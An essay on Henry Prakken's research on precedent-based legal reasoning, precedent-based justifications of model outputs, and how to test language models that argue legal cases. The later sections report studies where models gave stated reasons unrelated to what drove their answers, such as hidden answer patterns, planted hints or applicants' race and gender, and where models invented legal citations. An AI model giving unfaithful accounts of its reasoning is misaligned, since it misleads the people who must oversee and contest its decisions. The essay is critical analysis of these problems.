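Prakken gives an example about late benefit applications. Suppose a court accepted the excuse of a man who was ill and applied as soon as he recovered, although the municipality had told him the deadline in writing. That decision settles the case of another applicant who was ill, applied on recovery and never received such a letter, because the second case has the same factors for the excuse and one fewer against it.

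The woman with the child in hospital has a harder case. She applied as soon as her child came home, and she too had received the letter. But she was not ill herself, and she had applied late the year before. She can still *cite* the man's case, since the two cases share a factor in her favour. The municipality can *distinguish* it because her case lacks a factor that favoured him (illness) and has a new factor against her (the earlier late application).

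She has an answer to each. Her child's serious illness kept her from applying just as her own would have, so it can *substitute* for her own illness. She also looks after the child alone and has nobody to apply for her, which *cancels* the effect of the earlier lateness. If both answers hold, the old decision settles her case after all.

The theory does not determine whether the two claims hold. Prakken notes that lawyers support such claims by appealing to interests and values, here the applicant's family life against the municipality's interest in processing applications efficiently. The municipality may also cite a case that went the other way. Still, the comparison has reduced a vague dispute about reasonableness to two claims that either side can attack.

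Some features come in degrees, such as the number of days an application is late. AI and law researchers call these *dimensions*. If a court excused a ten-day delay, a six-day delay in otherwise identical circumstances is easier to excuse.

Degrees also matter when a program groups factors. "Applicant ill" and "child ill" might both establish an intermediate factor, "illness in the household", but a child's cold establishes it less strongly than a week in hospital. Trevor Bench-Capon objected that models with intermediate factors ignore such differences and so give wrong results. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, answer him with an example he had used, in which parents want to be consistent about giving ice cream. Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and he got ice cream. Emma made her bed but interrupted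 her teacher. She argues that she, like Max, behaved well at home and badly at school.

Prakken and van Woerkom treat behaviour at home and at school as dimensions, meaning scales from worse to better. Emma behaved at least as well as Max at home, but at school she interrupted a teacher, which is worse than his not paying attention, so Max's case does not decide hers. This reply is logical, but someone has to decide that interrupting is worse. In a benefits case, that ranking could determine the outcome, so the applicant would need to see it.

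### Precedents for a model's output

Prakken and his colleagues have also used precedent to justify the outputs of data-driven systems. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) treat a model's training examples as decided cases, and its output for a new person as a decision that needs defending. Their program gives the user a two-sided debate as the justification, which it generates without using the model's internal workings. One side cites the most similar past case with the same outcome, the other points out relevant differences or cites a counterexample, and the first side answers.

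They tested this on three public datasets, none of them legal. A case counts as consistent if the precedents do not also require the opposite outcome.

| Dataset | Cases | Consistent cases | Cases with a matching precedent that has no relevant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Telecom customers, staying or leaving | 7,032 | 48.4% | 91.5% |
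| Applicants to a master's programme, admitted or refused | 500 | 79.8% | 92.0% |

The high figures in the last column are less reassuring when one looks at wrong outputs. Prakken and Ratsma trained ordinary models on the data and had their program defend the predictions. For the telecom customers, it found a precedent without relevant differences for 96.9% of the correct predictions and 93.5% of the incorrect ones, so finding such a precedent is almost no evidence that a prediction is right. Precedents were a better guide for the master's applicants, where the program found them for 95.1% of the correct predictions and 68.8% of the incorrect ones.

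Inconsistent precedents explain much of this. Precedent required the programme both to admit and to refuse one applicant in the data. The programme had admitted someone whose scores were no better than the applicant's on any point, but had refused someone whose scores were at least as good on every point. Anyone shown only one of these precedents would think it decided the case.

Another weakness is that Prakken and Ratsma let the program infer from correlations which side a factor favours. In a legal system, a lawyer would determine this. In one of their examples, the program defends its prediction that a customer will stay partly by citing the fact that he is a man, while the customer in the precedent is a woman. This is harmless for a telephone subscription, but in a benefits case the program's argument would rest on the kind of statistical association that Prakken rejects as a legal ground.

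Later work has dealt with some of these problems. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), which Prakken co-wrote, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues built software for the theory and used it to determine which kinds of dataset suit it. Most of the datasets described in a short version of the paper are synthetic, with correct outcomes set by logical formulas. This let them check precisely how well the theory fits, which isn't possible with real case files because nobody has the formula. The theory assumes that a factor always favours the same side, so it fits badly when a factor's effect depends on another factor. In an example from Prakken and Ratsma, a purple colour suggests that a mushroom is edible only if the mushroom is large.

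In *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) changed the method to cope better with inconsistent outcomes. They also tested a version that uses the model's own earlier predictions as precedents, for when the training data are unavailable. This version is convenient but legally weaker because, unlike a past decision by a court or an authority, a model's past prediction has no claim to be followed. Citing it shows at most that the model treats similar people alike.

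### Are these the model's real grounds?

Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their justification can differ completely from the way the model reached its output. The original method can also defend any output, provided there is a past case to cite. When no favourable difference makes up for the unfavourable ones, the method allows the unfavourable ones to be dismissed as unimportant without further justification.

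A judge's written reasons may also differ from what led her to her decision, but a judge who cannot find grounds for her first impression is supposed to change her mind. A method that always finds reasons for the model's output cannot provide that check, and an authority could use it to give respectable reasons for a decision that the model based on bad ones.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She worries that a separate explanation system, if it is worse than the model, will distract users from correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their program makes no rival predictions. It shows which assumptions someone must accept for the output to be justified, which gives users grounds for criticism. This answers her worry about distraction but not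 her preference for understandable models. On that preference, they say only that researchers should develop and test every approach.

In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026) test a method in which precedents decide the case and the program can no longer assert that differences between cases don't matter. The reasons the program gives are therefore the ones that produced its result, except when it needs a fallback. It may find no justification for either outcome, which they rightly regard as useful information.

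More often, the program found a justification for both outcomes. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether offenders in the United States reoffend, this happened in 86% or 97% of cases, depending on how the program derived its priorities. It then chose the more common outcome. With the more elaborate way of deriving priorities, it was right in 75% of the cases where it could justify only one outcome, against 71% for a random forest, a standard opaque model. On cases held back for a final check, both were right 73% of the time. So a justification for only one outcome can be about as reliable as an opaque model's prediction, but on this dataset few people would get one.

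An older comparison by Nouwens and colleagues, which Peters and colleagues summarise, is closer to administrative practice. It used more than 30,000 Dutch cases about medical fitness to drive. Methods that relied purely on the theory of precedent were less accurate than an ordinary search for similar cases.

Bias is harder to detect than inconsistency. If officials had always refused people with dual nationality, their decisions could be consistent, and the program would find precedents for the next refusal. It would also learn from the correlation that dual nationality counts against an applicant. If the justification lists that factor, the applicant can object to it. But if the builders left nationality out of the data, the same bias may return through factors that seem neutral.

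### What a citizen could contest

Prakken's methods imply several ways to contest a justification based on precedents. An applicant could say that the program got a fact wrong or counted a factor for the wrong side. She could distinguish the precedent, or argue that the authority had decided it wrongly. She could also attack the claim that one difference makes up for another. Peters and colleagues point out that their method makes the priorities behind such claims explicit and "open to contestation", but that part of the process remains opaque when the program derives those priorities from another model, as theirs does. Prajescu and Confalonieri prefer argumentation to explanations that only show similar examples, partly because examples leave people to work out the underlying rule.

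Whether people could do any of this is unknown. Neither Prakken and Ratsma nor Peters and colleagues tested their justifications on users, and both call for such tests. The debates were never more than three steps deep in the 2026 experiments, but some are very wide, including one COMPAS justification with 1,093 branches. Prakken and Ratsma also mention a study in which people found decisions less just when the explanation relied on past cases. They suggest this may be because people understood those explanations better.

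The applicant's strongest response is to cite a similar case that went the other way, but this requires access to other people's files, which an authority will have privacy reasons to withhold. The choice of precedent is also fairly arbitrary, because Prakken and Ratsma's program found on average 77 equally good ones for each telecom customer. An applicant who sees only the precedent the authority's software selected can argue that her case differs from it, but she cannot find out whether another case would have helped her.

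## What must be tested before AI argues in legal cases

A language model can write legal arguments without anyone first entering rules or precedents, so it avoids the main practical weakness of argumentation systems. In his inaugural lecture of September 2024, Prakken asked whether such a model can argue as well as a good human lawyer. He concluded that nobody could tell yet, because researchers had no sound method for testing it. He advised against using generative AI where serious personal, legal or social interests are at stake until sound research had shown it to be reliable enough.

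### What an expert can check

Lawyers can read the rules and cases in a well-designed knowledge-based system to check whether they state the law correctly, and logicians and legal philosophers can assess its method of reasoning. Its output is easy to check because it is in a formal language and has only one meaning. A language model's knowledge and reasoning are very hard to check because nobody knows exactly what knowledge the model used or how it applied it. Testers mostly have to rely on its output, which is ordinary prose and may be vague or ambiguous.

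The benefits program excused only applications up to 7 days late. A lawyer who reads that rule sees the mistake at once and knows which applicants it affects. If a language model had learned a similar mistake, testers would notice only if they happened to try the right cases, and they would still have to guess which other cases it affected.

Prakken divides the testing of an argument into two parts. He leaves it to lawyers to judge whether the premises are correct, which is a legal question. Logic and argumentation theory address whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and they also help to judge whether someone has weighed the counterarguments properly. Logicians, linguists and psychologists have each studied some aspects of good argument, and he wants researchers to combine their work into one practical method.

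Prakken thinks the AI Act also makes such a method legally relevant. He expects authorities to consider the quality and reliability of high-risk systems, such as those that support judges, when they apply the Act's requirements. Nobody can confirm this before the duties for these systems start in December 2027. Article 15 supports him on accuracy by requiring an appropriate level of it, but does not mention the quality of arguments. A provider might therefore try to comply using only a score for correct outcomes, which Prakken would consider insufficient.

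### The evidence in 2024

Prakken's evidence came from models that are now obsolete. In one experiment he cites, GPT-3.5 invented legal information or sources in 69% of its answers. In another, GPT-4 did so in 43%, and commercial research tools that combine a language model with a search engine did so in 17% to 33%. When he asked ChatGPT six times who had supervised his doctorate, it gave different, wrong names each time.

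In June 2024 a Dutch district judge estimated damages "partly with the help of ChatGPT", which supplied the average lifespan of solar panels. Van Duin and Rietveld (2025) point out in *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* that this was the first known case of a Dutch judge using ChatGPT, and that the program could not yet search the web.

GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam. ChatGPT passed four American law school exams with marks at or near the bottom of the class, but failed the Brazilian and Portuguese bar exams. In *On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI*, Prakken (2024) calls such exams "only a rough proxy" for the ability to reason. A candidate can do well by knowing a lot of law, and a model may have seen the questions in its training data. Researchers found that GPT-3 did worse on invented statutes with meaningless terms, which it could not have seen before,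 than on real tax law.

Prakken was also worried by an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a series of multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model then tended to answer A even when B was correct, and it gave a substantive reason for A unrelated to the pattern. In more serious versions, a character's skin colour or gender influenced whether the model labelled them guilty of a crime.

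Prakken did not expect these findings to last forever. In *Generative AI and Law* (2024), a lecture for a series on AI in court, he remarked that "2023 is ancient history", and in his inaugural lecture he accepted that purely generative systems may one day be reliable enough. Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. mr. H. (Henry) Prakken* lists two 2025 interviews with the Dutch legal press, both titled "When do you step into the world of AI?", and none from 2026. His detailed case therefore dates from 2024 and needs checking against newer models.

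### Invented sources since then

The strongest models now rarely invent statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, had 33 models cite statutes from memory and compared the citations with the statute book. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none. Several smaller models invented about one in five citations, and one with additional legal training still invented 11%.

The results for court filings are less favourable. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations does not fall consistently from one GPT model to the next. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024. These results may be compatible with the Thai ones, because a country's statutes form a fairly small, closed collection, while courts have produced millions of judgments. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026)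 emphasises that the measured rate also depends on the database researchers check against. A real judgment that is missing from the database may count as invented.

*Commit or Abstain?* also cites a public tracker of court cases involving AI hallucinations. Of its 2,203 entries, 1,264 date from 2026. The cases show that people often fail to check the results, but they don't prove that models have got worse, since more people now use them. In November 2026 Mr. Online's *EHRM weert advocaat twee jaar (!) na gebruik fictieve AI-jurisprudentie* (2026) reported that the European Court of Human Rights had barred a lawyer for two years. She had cited judgments that did not exist and case law that contradicted her own arguments. A program that only checks whether a source exists would not catch the second error.

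People without a lawyer face a further risk. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may accept a user's mistaken idea of the law and base its answer on it. An applicant who wrongly believes that the savings limit does not apply to her could receive a well-written objection with a hopeless main argument, even if the citations are all real.

### Better reasoning, but whose reasons?

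Prakken had suggested using formal models of argument as a standard for judging what language models write. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) did this in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, using thousands of newly generated puzzles that no model could have memorised. In one of them, Alice says that the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan's statement defeats Charlie's, but nobody disputes Bob's, so we shouldn't believe Alice. GPT-4o left out Bob's statement and answered that we should believe her. It answered correctly when it got the same statements in a different order, although the order should make no difference.

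On puzzles with a single chain of up to 25 statements, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved all 75 it was given. It also solved 92% of 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. In each of its 22 mistakes, it wrongly accepted a witness's statement. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the paper's general conclusion that language models' reasoning is brittle needs new evidence.

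These puzzles test whether a conclusion follows, but they contain no law. *LEXAM* (2025) uses 340 exams from the University of Zurich's law faculty. On its open questions, GPT-5 scored 70 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 57. This is clear progress, but the test has some of the weaknesses Prakken criticised. The exams came from a public website, so models may have trained on them, and there are no student scores for comparison. The models also did worse on Swiss law than on international law, and worse in German than in English. A Dutch municipality therefore can't simply rely on English-language results.

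The format of an exam can greatly affect a model's score. Each multiple-choice question asks which of several statements are correct. When the researchers increased the number of possible answers from 4 to 32, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%. If it had been able to solve some questions and had guessed the rest, it should still have scored about 59%. With four options, a model can often eliminate the wrong ones by judging one or two statements, but 32 options cover every combination of five statements, so it has to judge all five correctly.

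Prakken's doubts about the reasons AI gives have held up better than his doubts about its ability. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises research in which models trained to reason gave more faithful reasons than other models, but when they relied on a planted hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Models can also give unfaithful reasons without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models could answer yes both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X.

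*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how far models' answers depended on the steps they wrote down. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. In o4-mini, a reasoning model, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical exam questions. The medical result is a bad sign for law, because legal questions are probably more like medical ones than like arithmetic. But an unnecessary step may still be true and a good legal ground.

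Prakken argues that it matters how a model reached its answer, because the law sometimes allows more than one decision and bias should not determine which one people get. He is replying to the objection that the parties and the appeal court judge a decision by its stated justification, just as they do when a human judge writes it. Suppose a model drafts decisions on late applications and is slightly stricter with applicants who have foreign names. Each refusal could give respectable grounds, and an expert who read them one by one would find nothing wrong. Testers would have to submit the same file many times under different names and compare the outcomes.

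Prakken's advice against generative AI depends on how reliable it is, so good enough evidence of reliability could overturn it. His reply about bias holds however accurate the model is, since every biased decision in the example is legally acceptable. Greater accuracy would also not turn a prediction into a legal ground or let lawyers read the rules a model follows. These points do not rule out language models, but a high exam score is not enough to decide whether an authority may use one.

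### Experts, officials and students

Prakken distinguishes verification, which checks whether developers built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. He also separates performance from usefulness, since a program may write excellent arguments and still be useless to an official who has no time to read them. He complains that research on predicting judgments measures only performance and rarely compares it with human performance, and he suspects the same is true of research on language models. He points to four older studies of knowledge-based systems as examples to follow in designing better tests.

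| System | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN, medical diagnosis, 1970s | Diagnoses and treatments of infections by the program and eight experts, rated by three senior experts | The program did best |
| Tessec, Dutch benefits, 1989 | Decisions by real workers in a laboratory, with and without the program | Better decisions with the program |
| Tessec, 1991 | 50 cases from before its introduction and 50 from after | Errors in 34 cases before and 18 after |
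| CATO, legal argument | Students' written arguments before and after lessons from the program or a human instructor | Both groups improved equally |

The MYCIN study is the best guide to having experts rate a model's reasons. Lawyers could rate decisions written by officials and by a model, preferably without knowing which was which. The lawyers would not always agree, since the three legal experts who marked the same 50 exam answers for *LEXAM* differed by almost two points on average on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers therefore need several raters to avoid mistaking one lawyer's taste for quality.

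Language models could do some of the marking. In the same study, a panel of three models came closer to the average of two experts' marks than the third expert did on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert was left out of the average. This weakens Prakken's claim that nobody knows how to test the output. However, the panel compared answers with a professor's model answer, which would not exist in a real dispute. The models also differed most from the experts where the experts disagreed, and litigants most need a careful assessment in those cases.

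What the raters judge also matters. In one study that Prakken reviews, mock jurors found the allegations proven in 88% of cases when a lawyer had written the complaint and in 80% when ChatGPT had. These verdicts measure how persuasive the complaints were, which the researchers took as a sign of quality, but a persuasive complaint can be legally wrong.

We learn little from expert ratings about what happens when officials use a program at work. The second Tessec study examined real decisions and found that the share of cases with errors fell from 68% to 36%. If the cases were a fair sample, that drop is too large to be due to chance. But a before-and-after comparison cannot show that Tessec caused it. The office may have trained its staff at the same time, the rules may have become simpler, or the later cases may have been easier. The laboratory experiment avoids these problems because it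 compared workers with and without the program, so the two studies together are fairly convincing. Still, more than a third of the later cases contained errors, and officials who trust a program may look less carefully for them.

CATO, a program that teaches students to argue from precedents, shows that a system can be useful without deciding anything. The study of CATO compared two groups who both had lessons, so it can't show how much students would have improved just by taking the test twice. It supports using argumentation systems to teach people or give them practice in arguing, as Prakken originally hoped, more than it supports using them to decide cases.

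A trial with judges would have to measure how AI affects their attention, as well as errors. Mr. Online's *Onderzoekers waarschuwen* (October 2026) reported that Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks of the University of Amsterdam had warned that AI can change what judges notice in a case and consider important. A judge who reads a model's summary first may never see a detail that the summary left out. Researchers could test this by giving all the judges the full file and half of them a model's summary as well, then asking each judge which points decide the case.

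None of the studies that Prakken cites tested whether the people affected by a decision could challenge it. A test of contestability would have to include those people. For example, researchers could put known mistakes in some refusal letters and count how many applicants find them. Prajescu and Confalonieri also list validation in judicial settings among the open problems for argumentation-based systems, so this gap is not limited to language models. Prakken's colleagues are still working on evaluation methods. AlgoSoc's *Correct Legal Reasoning in Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026–2027 project by Utrecht and Tilburg to study what makes an AI system's legal reasoning sound and how to evaluate it.

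### A language model as interpreter

In the meantime, Prakken proposes a hybrid in which a knowledge-based core does the legal reasoning and a language model translates between the user's language and the core's formal language. He borrowed the idea of such a "conversational interface" from the linguist Piek Vossen. The police tool for web-shop fraud already works similarly, though with much simpler language software.

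The translation is the weak point. An applicant might write that her sister's savings are temporarily in her account, and the language model might record them as her own. The core would then correctly apply the savings limit to a false fact and produce a valid argument for refusing her. Small error rates also add up. If each case depends on 20 facts and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, about a third of cases will contain at least one wrong fact, assuming the errors are independent. The model can also make errors when it turns the core's reasons into a letter, such as adding a ground that the core never used.

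These mistakes are easier to find than mistakes in free legal argument, because one can compare the recorded facts with what the applicant wrote. The program could show her a list of those facts and ask her to correct it before the core starts. This works well for a date or an amount, but less well if the model has already recorded that she "had no reasonable excuse". That is a legal judgment, and she may not realise that she can dispute it. The language model should therefore extract only ordinary facts and leave the legal terms to the core.

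That means the core takes more work to build, because it then needs rules or precedents for every vague term. Prakken suggests that language models could help here too, by extracting this knowledge from legislation and case law. The results of such extraction were modest for a long time but had improved significantly by 2023. Using a language model this way seems safer than having it translate each applicant's story, since lawyers can check the extracted rules once, before anyone relies on them. Someone would still have to update the rules when the law changes.

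The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt holds that contestability also requires scientifically testable claims about the models themselves. Applicants can dispute the rules and arguments in the core of Prakken's hybrid system, but the language model that reads their letters remains opaque, so her requirement still applies to it. A developer could state that a particular version records the amount of savings correctly in 99% of letters, which people can test, unlike the claim that the system "understands your letter". The developer could also publish what counts as an error and which kinds of letter it used, so that critics could repeat the test on letters from people who write Dutch as a second language. The error rate for those letters may be much higher than 1%, and their writers may find it hardest to notice that the program has misread them.
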